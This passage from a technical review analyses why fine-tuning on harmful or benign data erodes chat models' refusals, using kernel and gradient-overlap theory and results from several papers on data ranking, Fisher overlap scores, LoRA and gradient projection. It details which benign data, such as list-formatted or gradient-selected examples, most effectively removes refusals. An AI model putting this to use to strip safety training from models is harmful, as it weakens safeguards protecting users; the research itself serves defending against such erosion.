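The constant rate of 0.05 is also a simplification. During training to comply with harmful requests, the residual stays large while the model confidently refuses them, then shrinks as compliance becomes likely. With a fixed kernel, margins should therefore fall at a nearly constant rate at first and more slowly later.

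The six-step run by Qi, Panda and colleagues has roughly this shape. The share of harmful answers was 1.5%, 22.4%, 76.4% and 87.9% after zero, two, four and six steps. In log-odds, these are about −4.2, −1.2, 1.2 and 2.0, so successive pairs of steps added 2.9, 2.4 and 0.8. This is a rough check, because the log-odds of an overall rate equal a margin only if every request has the same margin and the model samples its answers. Many nonlinear accounts could also fit four points. A proper test would record the margins themselves at every step and compare them with the kernel's forecast.

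### Strong conflicts and accumulated weak ones

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, break the kernel into parts. A language model computes its scores by multiplying its final hidden state h (its internal summary of the text so far) by a readout matrix W. Training W and training the rest of the network each contribute a term to the kernel:

K(x, u) = (h(x) · h(u)) I + W B(x, u) Wᵀ

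where I is the identity matrix and B is the kernel of the hidden states with respect to the other weights. The first term is the simple case above, with k equal to the similarity of the two hidden states, which they found was positive for most pairs of contexts. The second term lets a push on one token move the scores of others.

The second term probably matters for harmless training data. Suppose a chat model gives "Sure" a high probability as the first word of its answer to a database question, but the training answer starts with the SQL command "SELECT". The first term lowers the score of "Sure" on other prompts too, including harmful ones, which raises the margin between "I" and "Sure". Yet when Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on SQL queries, harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 15.4%. If a fixed kernel explains this, the damage must come through the second term, through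 later tokens in the training answers, or through compliant openings other than "Sure". A test should include several choices of b, because a single choice could miss the damage.

Ren and colleagues distinguish two ways new data can lower the probability of an old answer. In a collision, a few training tokens conflict strongly with the model's predictions. In erosion, many weak conflicts push in the same direction and add up. This meaning of "erosion" is narrower than the one in "safety erosion", which could happen through either process.

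They detect potential collisions by the squared length of the residual, which they call the energy of a training token:

E = ‖e_y − p‖² = 1 − 2p(y) + ‖p‖²

Energy is close to its maximum of 2 when the model puts nearly all its probability on one wrong token. In the earlier example, where the model gives a refusing token 98% probability and the training token 1%, the energy is about 1.94. The first token of a compliant answer to a harmful request is therefore a likely source of collisions.

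Their example of erosion is a model trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, and tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where it should reply with a letter from A to D. Training on each GSM8K solution slightly raises the probability of an opening such as "To solve this", and over thousands of examples the model starts to write solutions where it should give a letter. In a related run, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on 50,000 synthetic mathematics problems, and the share of its MMLU responses that ignored the instruction to give only a letter rose from 11.4% to 63.7%. Its accuracy hardly changed (69.4% to 68.1%) when letters found anywhere in the response were counted. The model kept its knowledge but changed how it opened its answers, much as a chat model can stop refusing without forgetting which requests are harmful.

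If erosion consists of many weak conflicts, removing the strongest ones should do little to prevent it. In that run, ignoring every training token with an energy above 1.5 only reduced the share of non-compliant responses from 63.7% to 55.1%. Changing the format of the new data worked better. Ren and colleagues first trained base models to answer MMLU with the labels "Question" and "Answer", then fine-tuned them on GSM8K with either the same labels or "Problem" and "Result". The table gives the share of MMLU responses that followed the instructions when the models were tested with the original labels.

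| Model | Before GSM8K | After GSM8K, same labels | After GSM8K, different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 97.4% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0% | 44.8% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100.0% | 68.6% | 100.0% |

The models still learned GSM8K with the new labels. Most of the damage moved to MMLU questions that used those labels, where Qwen3-4B followed the instructions only 13.3% of the time.

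The method worked less well on instruction-tuned models, which are closer to the models whose loss of safety training is at issue. Before training on GSM8K, Qwen3-4B-Instruct followed the instructions 85.9% of the time with the labels that suited it best. This fell to zero after training with the same labels and to 32.1% after training with the other labels. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the figure fell from 97.0% to 39.9% and 44.9%, respectively. None of these experiments measured refusals, but they suggest that training on harmless data would weaken refusals less if the data were in a different format from users' requests.

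Ren and colleagues also derive an approximation to the kernel formula that needs little compute and no gradients. At the starting weights, it predicts the size of an interaction fairly well, but in deep models it got the sign right only about half the time. The signs became much more reliable after about 100 updates. Forecasting a safety failure that takes five or ten steps therefore requires computing the actual gradients.

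Their results provide little evidence about whether the kernel stays fixed. The theory describes one training step at a time, and they recommend recomputing the approximation as training continues. A model could also learn new features tied to the "Problem" and "Result" labels, which would produce the same protection.

### From one margin to the probability of a safe answer

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply the kernel formula to all safe and unsafe answers at once. In their simplest case the response is a single token. Let S be the total probability of the safe tokens, q⁺ the model's distribution over tokens given that its choice is safe, and q⁻ the distribution given that it is unsafe. One step at that prompt, towards a target distribution t, changes S by

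change in S ≈ η S(1 − S) (q⁺ − q⁻)ᵀ K (t − p)

Dividing by S(1 − S) gives the change in the log-odds of a safe answer. With only one safe token and one unsafe token, this is the refusal margin formula. The general version does not require choosing a and b.

The factor S(1 − S) explains why early damage is hard to see. Lowering the log-odds of a safe answer by 0.05 reduces its probability by only about 0.05 percentage points when the log-odds start at 4.5, but by 1.25 points when they start at zero. An evaluation that counts refusals could therefore miss most of the drift.

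For longer responses, Huang and colleagues add up such terms over all positions and weight each possible prefix by its probability. In their formula, S(1 − S) is close to zero once the opening words have settled whether the answer will be safe. This accounts for the greater importance of early tokens better than their own explanation, which is that short prefixes are more probable. The probabilities of all prefixes of a given length add up to 1, so every position has the same total weight.

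One analysis splits the residual t − p into a "driving force" that comes from t and a "rebound force" that comes from −p. The rebound force pushes down whatever the model currently predicts, and the driving force cancels it exactly if the training targets match those predictions. Despite its name, the rebound force is not a pull back towards the pre-trained model, because nothing in the formula refers to that model.

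The split does lead to a useful prediction. If K is the identity matrix, the rebound force is

−S Σ(q⁺)² + (1 − S) Σ(q⁻)²

where each sum runs over all tokens. The first sum is 1 if every refusal opens with the same token, and 0.1 if refusals are spread evenly over ten openings. With S at 98%, the rebound force is therefore about ten times stronger for the uniform refusals. For a training answer that starts with the only unsafe token, varied refusals would reduce the total fall in log-odds by almost half.

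To test this, Huang and colleagues trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to many different styles. They then fine-tuned the models on either harmful answers or Alpaca's ordinary instructions. At the same level of safety, models trained on narrower sets lost it faster in both cases. This fits the prediction, but the sets also differ in their gradients and in how well the models learned from them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the forces directly in models of this size.

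They also found that a model relearns a behaviour faster the longer it originally trained on it, even when later training has returned its safety score to the starting level. They attribute this to lasting changes in q⁺ and q⁻, which are possible with a fixed kernel. But the first round of training could also have changed the kernel in a way that made the behaviour easier to relearn. Their analysis assumes a relatively stable kernel, citing Ren and Sutherland's measurements, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

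### Four predictions

If a fixed kernel governs safety erosion, four things should follow. Feature learning leads to the opposite expectation in each case.

| If the kernel stays fixed | If the model learns new features |
|---|---|
| Gradients at the starting weights rank datasets by how much they will lower refusal margins. | The ranking gets worse as training continues, and data with little starting overlap can do serious damage. |
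| Small effects add up. Over a short run, two datasets lower a margin by the sum of their separate effects. | Training on one dataset changes how strongly the other acts, so the joint effect can be far from the sum. |
| Removing the overlap protects refusals. Updates perpendicular to the gradients of the margins leave those margins unchanged. | The stored gradients go out of date, and protection fades unless someone recomputes them. |
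| The gradients of the margins stay constant during the run. | The gradients change substantially by the time refusals disappear. |

A correct ranking of datasets by how dangerous they are is weak evidence for a fixed kernel, because the first few steps may be enough to determine the ranking even if the model learns new features later. Predicting how far each margin will fall is a harder test. Gradient projection, which removes from each update the part that lies along stored gradients, can fail even with a fixed kernel if the requests used to compute those gradients do not represent the ones in the test.

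In longer runs, the effects of two datasets may not add up, even in a linear model. If both datasets teach the same thing, training on the first shrinks the residual on the second, so their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The measured joint effect should therefore be compared with that of a simulated linearized model trained on both datasets in the same order.

Additivity also implies that the learning-rate schedule should hardly matter. With a fixed kernel and small steps of gradient descent, changing the learning rate changes only how fast the model moves along its path. Qi, Panda and colleagues report results that seem to contradict this. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Samsum, a set of dialogues with summaries, raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they increased the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, the share rose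 to just 3.8%, and the model learned to summarize just as well. On the SQL data, the same change reduced harmful answers from 15.4% to 3.3%. These runs lasted more than 600 steps, so the slower start reduced the sum of the learning rates over all steps by less than 1%.

A fixed kernel with small steps of plain gradient descent cannot easily explain such a large difference. But the runs used a version of Adam, whose first steps move every weight by a similar amount, however small its gradient. These steps could damage refusals even in a linearized model, and later training on summaries would not necessarily repair them. Training the linearized model with both schedules would show whether the optimizer alone explains the result. On the 100 harmful examples, the slower start made almost no difference (88.9% and 89.4%).

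### Where the account should work best

The kernel account should fit fine-tuning on harmless tasks better than training to comply with harmful requests. Malladi and colleagues do not draw this inference themselves, but it can be drawn from their natural-task condition, which depends on a small initial error. A capable chat model already answers most ordinary instructions well, so its initial error on them is small, whereas better safety training increases the initial error on compliant answers to harmful requests.

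The results on shallow alignment qualify this. The large error on compliant answers is concentrated in their first few tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat often continued a harmful answer after its opening, so the rest of the answer may be close to a natural task. The kernel forecast is therefore least reliable for the tokens that determine the refusal margin.

Second, harmless data can also produce large errors at the start of the response. Qi, Panda and colleagues found large first-token gradients on both Samsum and the SQL data. They explain that Llama-2-7B-Chat assigned high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the training answers began with the content. Most of the damage occurred while these gradients were large. After ten steps, the rate of harmful answers had reached 22.1% with Samsum and 13.6% with the SQL data, compared with 25.5% and 14.9% at the end of training.

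Whether a task is natural therefore depends on how its answers are worded, not only on whether its topic is harmless. One could test this by rewriting the training answers to begin as the model would, without changing their content. If the inference is right, the rewritten data should produce smaller first-token gradients, less safety erosion and a closer match between the measured margins and the kernel's predictions.

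## Whether gradient overlap identifies the data and updates that erode safety

If the kernel stays fixed, gradients at the starting weights should predict which data will lower refusal margins most. Researchers have tested versions of this prediction since 2024, mostly by ranking harmless training examples and fine-tuning on the top and bottom of the ranking.

### Ranking harmless examples

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, filtered harmful content out of Alpaca and Dolly, another public set of instructions and answers, then ranked the remaining examples by their similarity to a few harmful requests with compliant answers. They measured similarity in two ways. Representation matching compares the model's hidden states at the end of each answer. Gradient matching compares loss gradients, scaled to equal length, over the first ten tokens of each answer, and subtracts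 the example's similarity to refusals of the same requests.

Gradient matching is close to a kernel forecast of the refusal margin. Write g(u) for the loss gradient on a training example u. To first order, one step on u raises the log-probability of another answer v by η g(u) · g(v). If g_harm and g_safe are the average gradients of the compliant answers and the refusals, the score

g(u) · g_harm − g(u) · g_safe

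is proportional to how much one step on u favours compliance over refusal. That is the fall in a refusal margin measured over ten tokens instead of one. Loss gradients contain the residual, so the score includes it too, although the scaling removes information about size. Representation matching leaves the residual out, and resembles only the hidden-state term in the decomposition by Ren and colleagues.

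He et al. fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 examples, for 25 steps each, and tested it on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. GPT-3.5 scored the answers. The table gives the share of answers with the worst possible score, averaged over five runs. The share was zero before fine-tuning.

| Training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 most similar by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
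| 100 most similar by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 least similar by gradient | 3.8% | 17.5% |

Training on 100 explicitly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the top-ranked Alpaca examples did about as much damage as openly harmful ones. The ranking worked less well at the bottom of Dolly, where the examples did more damage than random ones, though both figures varied a lot between runs.

Subtracting the similarity to refusals was essential. Without it, the most similar Dolly examples gave 4.9% and the least similar 47.9%, the reverse of the intended order. On Alpaca the figures were 46.6% and 53.1%. He et al. suspect unidentified confounding factors, but the margin formula offers a simpler explanation. If a step raises the log-probability of a compliant answer by 0.1 and that of a refusal by 0.2, the margin rises and the model becomes safer, but a score that ignores refusals counts the step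 as dangerous.

The same reasoning could explain why training on random Alpaca examples raised the share of harmful answers from zero to 13% in their results. The gradients of these examples had an average cosine similarity of about −0.04 with the harmful gradients, so a first step on them should make the harmful answers slightly less likely. The share can still rise in a linear model if refusals lose probability faster than compliant answers do.

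### What the dangerous examples had in common

Many of the top-ranked examples had answers in the form of lists, bullet points or calculations. He and colleagues checked whether these formats were themselves a risk. Fine-tuning on 100 randomly chosen list examples from Alpaca led to 39.4% harmful answers, and fine-tuning on 100 mathematics examples led to 56.3%. When they rewrote the answers in randomly chosen examples as lists, with no other change, the share rose from 13.0% to 55.5%.

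The rewriting experiment is the most informative of these because it kept the subject matter the same. Its result fits the evidence that opening tokens largely determine whether a chat model complies, since a model that has learned to start with "1." has already passed the point where it would refuse. The experiment also shows that how dangerous a dataset is can depend on wording that no content filter would flag.

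On the GSM8K mathematics problems, selecting training examples by gradient ranking affected safety much more than accuracy. Models trained on the highest-ranked, random and lowest-ranked examples gave harmful answers 53.4%, 41.0% and 19.4% of the time, while their accuracy was 21.0%, 21.0% and 19.2%. Representation matching reversed the order, with harmful answer rates of 18.3% for the top examples and 47.3% for the bottom ones. The missing residual may explain this reversal.

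Examples ranked highly using Llama-2-7B-Chat also damaged the safety of other models more than random examples did. The share of harmful answers was 61.8% with the gradient-ranked examples and 28.8% with random ones for Llama-2-13B-Chat, 43.3% and 25.9% for Llama-3-8B-Chat, and 48.8% and 34.2% for Gemma-7B-Instruct. Each model has its own kernel, so this transfer probably means that the ranking partly detects something many models share, such as a reaction to answer format. The ranking also depended on the reference examples. When these concerned hate speech instead of illegal activities, the top-ranked Alpaca examples led to only 40.2% harmful answers.

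Most of the damage came early. In one comparison, the top examples gave 48.8% after one five-step pass and 54.8% after five passes. A first-order forecast is most likely to work in runs this short. He and colleagues also found that smaller batches made the top GSM8K examples more harmful, and suggest that small batches follow individual gradients more closely. But for a fixed number of passes, smaller batches also mean more steps, which could increase the harm even if the direction of the updates stayed the same.

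### Rankings over longer runs

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the gradient ranking a harder test. They divided each ranking into five levels, took 1,000 examples from each, and trained with LoRA for ten passes, or about 1,250 steps. If a ranking is good, harm should fall steadily from the first level to the last. With the gradient method of He and colleagues, it did so in only one of six combinations of model and dataset.

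They compared it with a risk score of their own. To compute the score, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions with safe and unsafe answers, and recorded how its weights moved. This gave a "danger direction". They got a "safety direction" in the same way from preference training on safe answers. An example's score is the projection of its one-step weight update onto the danger direction minus the update's projection onto the safety direction, with the update to each weight matrix scaled to unit length. The table shows the share of harmful answers after training on each level of Dolly.

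| Model and ranking | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, gradient matching | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, direction score | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, gradient matching | 22.4% | 4.4% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, direction score | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

Gradient matching did poorly even on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model on which He and colleagues had developed it. The ranking worked over 25 steps and failed over 1,250, as one would expect if the model learns new features. However, the longer runs also used LoRA, ten times as many examples and different test questions. The reimplementation also appears to take gradients over whole answers rather than the first ten tokens. These differences could account for much of the failure.

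The direction score is also a kernel quantity. In a linearized model, fine-tuning on unsafe answers moves the weights by a weighted sum of those answers' gradients, so projecting a new example's update onto that movement adds up kernel values between the new example and the unsafe ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues derive another first-order approximation, in which the projection is proportional to how much lower the example's loss is in the unsafe model than in the original. If that approximation were accurate, one could rank examples by comparing the two losses, without computing gradients.

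Across three models, two datasets and two danger directions, harm fell steadily from level to level in 10 of 12 cases. The average gap between the highest and lowest levels was 49.9 percentage points. A reward model that rates each example's safety from its text produced an average gap of 43.8 points, but harm fell steadily in only one of six cases. So some of the "benign" examples at the extremes probably have text that looks less safe, and gradients help most in ordering the examples in between.

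Wang, Zhang and colleagues computed the danger-direction scores at late checkpoints of pilot fine-tuning runs, such as step 5,850 for Qwen3-8B, so this success does not show that scores computed from the starting weights would predict harm. They looked for checkpoints where safety was most sensitive to movement along the danger direction, but sometimes passed over the most sensitive one because its scores did not predict harm consistently. Choosing checkpoints partly by how well their scores predicted harm makes the reported accuracy too optimistic.

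The results depended heavily on which weights were used to compute the scores. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, using less sensitive weights reduced the gap from 68.7 to 37.3 points. If the kernel were fixed, output gradients would be the same at every checkpoint, so this is some evidence that the kernel changed, though not conclusive, because residuals change during training even when the kernel does not.

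They also tracked the weights during training. When Qwen3-8B was trained on Dolly, its weights moved quickly in the danger direction at first, while its average safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed. They interpret this as the model leaving a region where small weight changes have little effect on safety. But they always chose the most likely token when generating answers, so a steady fall in refusal margins could produce the same pattern.

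Two other papers disagree somewhat about how much gradient direction explains. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) examines models that became broadly harmful after training on insecure code. The gradients of the insecure code aligned with those of the models' harmful answers. This alignment distinguished insecure examples from closely matched secure ones with an AUC of up to 0.865, meaning that a random insecure example ranked above a random secure one up to 86.5% of the time. Because the harmful answers came from models that had already become harmful, the method can trace damage to its source only after the damage has occurred.

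*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that avoiding examples with strongly conflicting gradients reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 83.0% to 54.2% in one case. It concludes that conflict affects the severity of the damage, but that damage can occur without it. Serious damage from data with little initial gradient overlap would favour feature learning as the explanation. But examples without strong conflicts can still have many weak ones, which may add up in a fixed-kernel model too.

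### Similarity between safety data and later data

A developer could also look for overlap by checking how closely the new data resemble the examples that taught the model to refuse. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. To control the safety training, they started from the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B and trained them on ordinary conversations plus 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. They chose safety examples whose hidden states were most similar to those of a later fine-tuning dataset, least similar, or neither, and then fine-tuned the models on that dataset.

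Models were usually safer after fine-tuning if their safety data was dissimilar to the fine-tuning data. When Llama-2-7B had 5,000 safety examples and was fine-tuned on Alpaca, 44.7% of its answers were harmful with similar safety data, 41.3% with random data and 39.7% with dissimilar data. Across two models, two amounts of safety data and four fine-tuning datasets, the dissimilar set did better than the similar one in 15 of 16 comparisons without additional defences. The exception was Llama-2-7B with 5,000 safety examples, fine-tuned on openly harmful data, where 69.7% of answers were harmful with dissimilar safety data and 67.0% with similar data.

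Many of the differences are only a few points, and some existed before fine-tuning. For example, fine-tuning Llama-2-13B on Samsum gave 80.3% harmful answers with similar safety data and 70.0% with dissimilar data. But before fine-tuning, the 13B models with 5,000 similar safety examples were already less safe, averaging 16.7% harmful answers against 10.3% for those with dissimilar examples. The amount of safety data often mattered more than its similarity. With 1,000 dissimilar examples instead of 5,000, harmful answers from Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca rose from 39.7% to 45.3%.

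The direction of the effect fits the theory if refusals and ordinary answers share features but require conflicting outputs from them, the combination that causes the most forgetting in Shan and colleagues' formula. Hsiung and colleagues instead favor the explanation that safety training on a narrow set of examples overfits to them. Hidden-state similarity cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, because it measures neither the residuals nor the complete kernel.

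They also found that a group of 100 list-style Alpaca examples, chosen for their similarity to one another, damaged safety more than the 100 examples that most resembled harmful data. A kernel account can explain this without assuming any special link to harmful content. The sum of 100 gradients of length 1 has length 10 if they are perpendicular to one another, but length 100 if they all point the same way. When the gradients align, even a small harmful component accumulates at every step.

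### A score based on the Fisher matrix

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap of whole updates instead of ranking examples. Their Overlap Score uses the Fisher information matrix, the average outer product of log-probability gradients. They estimated this matrix from 100 safe answers in BeaverTails.

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of safe answer i at the starting weights, and let Δ be the total change in the weights during fine-tuning. With N safe answers, the estimated Fisher matrix is

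F = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

and the score is the quadratic form

ΔᵀFΔ = (1/N) Σᵢ (gᵢ · Δ)²

Each gᵢ · Δ is the first-order change in the log-probability of one safe answer, so the score is the mean of the squares of these changes. If the changes for two safe answers are −2 and −1, the score is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5.

Stacking the gradients gᵢ as the rows of G₀ turns the right-hand side into (1/N)‖G₀Δ‖². This is the forgetting formula in Lemma 1 of Doan and colleagues, divided by the number of old examples, with log-probabilities as the outputs. If plain gradient descent on a linearized model produced the update, then Δ = G₁ᵀa, where G₁ holds the new data's output gradients and a adds up the residuals over the steps, multiplied by the learning rate. Substituting this gives

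ΔᵀFΔ = (1/N) ‖K(X₀, X₁) a‖²

so the Fisher matrix and the cross-task kernel describe the same forgetting. The Fisher version takes the movement of the weights as given, while the kernel version calculates it from the new data.

Springer and colleagues also relate the score to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and fine-tuned models. For small changes, the divergence is about half the quadratic form, provided the answers used to compute F are sampled from the model itself. The BeaverTails answers were not sampled this way, so it is safer to interpret the score as the mean squared change.

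They call the score predictive because it requires no safety test. But a developer can compute it only after the run finishes, because Δ is the weight change at the end of training.

The score also leaves out information needed to forecast refusals. Squaring removes the sign, so training that makes safe answers more likely scores as high as training that makes them less likely by the same amount. Springer and colleagues compute a score for each weight matrix and average the results, which ignores cancellation between matrices. If changes to one matrix raise an answer's log-probability by 1 and changes to another lower it by 1, the log-probability stays the same, but both matrices contribute to the average.

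To save memory, they compress each gradient and weight change to 4,096 numbers by random projection. The typical error in an inner product is then about 1/√4096, or 1.6%, of the product of the two lengths. This error is small for closely aligned vectors but not for the cosines He and colleagues found, which were only 0.05 for list examples and 0.01 for GSM8K. Squaring the errors also adds a positive bias that grows with the squared length of the update, so a large update can score higher than a small one even if neither overlaps with the safety gradients.

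### Results on seven datasets

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Three were ordinary data. "Alpaca Top 100" was the set that He and colleagues had selected by gradient matching on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Two more consisted of risky financial advice and bad medical advice, and the last was openly harmful. Gemini-2.5-Flash rated the answers to the 520 AdvBench queries from 1 (harmless) to 5, with these average scores:

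| Dataset | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Samsum | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, random 100 | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
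| Openly harmful | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the Overlap Score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the ordinary ones. The two bad-advice datasets scored about as high as the openly harmful data, and the ordinary datasets scored much lower. This is evidence that damaging updates change the probabilities of safe answers more than ordinary updates do, at least to first order.

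The exception was Alpaca Top 100, whose Overlap Score did not stand out from those of the ordinary datasets, even though full fine-tuning on it raised LLaMA's harmfulness to 3.70. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the variety of the Alpaca examples could explain this. The score may also give too little weight to the first token of a safe answer, where a large change can decide whether the model refuses but is only one contribution to the log-probability of the entire answer.

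GSM8K on Qwen looks like a second exception, since full fine-tuning on this low-overlap dataset gave a harmfulness of 3.42. These failures weaken the practical case for the score, because a geometric measure would be most useful for datasets that look harmless, as Alpaca Top 100 and GSM8K do. A person could recognize the bad-advice datasets by reading them.

With LoRA, the Overlap Score had no clear relation to harmfulness. This may be because four of the seven LLaMA runs had harmfulness scores between 1.10 and 1.31, which left little variation to explain. Springer and colleagues instead suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, or that curvature matters more under LoRA.

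A difference between the LoRA and full kernels cannot explain this result, because the score uses the actual change in the weights, and gᵢ · Δ is the first-order effect of that change whatever method produced it. The failure must come from the first-order approximation, from the way the score compresses and combines these effects, or from a weak link between the probabilities of safe answers and harmfulness.

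### Whether LoRA and full fine-tuning could share a kernel

On LLaMA, Alpaca Top 100 raised harmfulness to only 1.18 with LoRA, against 3.70 with full fine-tuning. This gap can be consistent with the argument by Malladi and colleagues that the two methods have similar kernels, because similar kernels guarantee similar results only if both runs move equally far along the path that the kernel determines. Suppose a request has a refusal margin of 4 and there are only two possible opening tokens. If LoRA lowers the margin by 1 and full fine-tuning lowers it by 5, the chance of refusal is 95% after LoRA and 27% after full fine-tuning.

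LoRA could easily have travelled less far. Springer and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods on each model, but the same number has a different effect in each. LoRA adds (α/r)BA to a weight matrix, where α is a scaling constant, and here α was 128 and the rank r was 64. A common initialization gives the entries of A a variance of 1/(3k) for a layer with k inputs. With B at zero, the LoRA kernel for that layer is then about

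(α/r)² × r/(3k)

times the full kernel. For k = 3,072, the width of LLaMA-3.2-3B's hidden states, this is 4 × 64/9,216, or 1/36. Adam changes the exact figure but does not compensate for the small size of A. The LoRA runs made three passes through the data and the full runs made one, which offsets only part of the difference.

However, a uniform slowdown does not easily explain the rest of the table. LoRA made LLaMA more harmful than full fine-tuning did on risky financial advice (4.71 against 3.82) and on openly harmful data (4.89 against 4.51). A shared kernel would fit these results only if harmfulness peaked and then declined as full fine-tuning continued, perhaps because overtrained models give vaguer answers that the judge rates as less harmful. Scores recorded throughout training would show whether this happened.

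*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) finds that safety under LoRA generally worsened during the first two passes and then improved, so the LoRA runs on LLaMA could have been past their worst point after three passes. LoRA also cannot be assumed to always change the weights less than full training, because *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) finds larger changes with LoRA in most layers during safety training on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

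Other results suggest that LoRA and full fine-tuning have something in common. On Qwen, where the learning rate was twice as high, Alpaca Top 100 gave 3.15 with LoRA and 3.68 with full fine-tuning, a much smaller gap. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also used scores from LoRA gradients to rank Dolly examples for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B. Harm fell steadily across the five levels, from 10.7% to 2.6%. This supports a shared ranking but not necessarily a shared kernel, because properties of the examples, such as answer format, could produce the same order.

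A fairer comparison would stop both runs at the same loss on the new data and then compare their refusal margins. If the two kernels are fixed and differ only by a constant factor, the margins should match under plain gradient descent, whatever the learning rates. Repeating the LoRA run at several ranks would show whether any remaining difference comes from the low-rank approximation to the kernel.

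## Whether removing gradient overlap protects safety

If gradient overlap causes safety erosion, gradient projection should prevent it by removing the overlap from each update. Researchers first tested projection on image classifiers and have since used related methods to protect refusals in chat models.

### Projecting updates away from old gradients

The basic algorithm comes from *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019), and its name is usually shortened to OGD. It has two stages:

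- After training on the old task, compute the gradient of the model's output on each of a sample of old examples. Subtract from each gradient any part that lies along the vectors already stored, then store the remainder.
- While training on the new task, compute the ordinary loss gradient g and subtract its component along each stored vector v. The weights then follow g − Σ (g · v / ‖v‖²)v instead of g.

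The subtraction in the first stage matters because the formula is correct only if its vectors are perpendicular to one another. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives the formula with raw gradients in place of the vectors v. With raw gradients (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), for example, which are not perpendicular, the formula turns an update of (1, 0, 1) into (−0.5, −0.5, 1), which still overlaps with both gradients. The correct result is (0, 0, 1).

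If the kernel is fixed, OGD leaves the model's outputs on the stored examples unchanged, because every update is perpendicular to their gradients. An old example that was not stored is protected only to the extent that its gradient lies in the span of the stored gradients. If the stored gradient is (1, 0) and another old example has gradient (0.8, 0.6), each unit of movement along the second axis still changes that example's output by 0.6.

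The guarantee also requires plain gradient descent. Suppose the stored gradient is (1, 2) and the projected update is (2, −1), which is perpendicular to it. Adam's early steps roughly follow only the signs of the update's components, so they would move the weights along (1, −1). That direction has an inner product of −1 with the stored gradient. Projecting the gradient before passing it to Adam therefore doesn't fully protect old outputs, even in a linear model.

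Storing gradients takes a lot of memory. At two bytes per entry, 100 gradients of a model with seven billion weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Doan and colleagues proposed a cheaper version, PCA-OGD, which computes gradients for a larger sample but stores only the d leading directions, those that account for most of the gradients' total squared length. If the sample includes every old example, forgetting after one later task is at most

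(s_{d+1} × distance moved)²

where s_{d+1} is the largest singular value among the directions left out. A few directions are enough if the singular values fall quickly. On Rotated MNIST, 200 directions explained about 91% of the variance, and PCA-OGD with 100 stored directions did about as well as OGD with 200. The saving was smaller on Permuted MNIST, where the data have less structure to compress.

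Doan and colleagues also analysed GEM-NT, which stores old examples instead of gradients. At each step, it recomputes the average loss gradient for each old task and projects the update away from these averages. For squared loss, an example's loss gradient is its output gradient multiplied by the model's error, so well-learned examples contribute little to the average. Suppose two old examples from the same task have output gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model's errors on them are 0 and 0.1. The average loss gradient is (0, 0.05), so projection protects only the second example, even though the model has learned the first one perfectly. The same problem could arise with refusals, because a model that refuses with near certainty has small loss gradients on its refusals.

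### Why stored gradients go out of date

For example, a model with two weights and the output f = w₁w₂ has the gradient (1, 1) at its starting point (1, 1), so OGD allows movement only along (1, −1). Moving the weights to (1 + t, 1 − t) changes the output from 1 to 1 − t², an error of 0.01 at t = 0.1 and 0.25 at t = 0.5. The gradient is now (1 − t, 1 + t), so moving orthogonally to the stored gradient no longer keeps the output constant, even to first order. Springer and colleagues argue from curvature that fixed projections must fail in this way.

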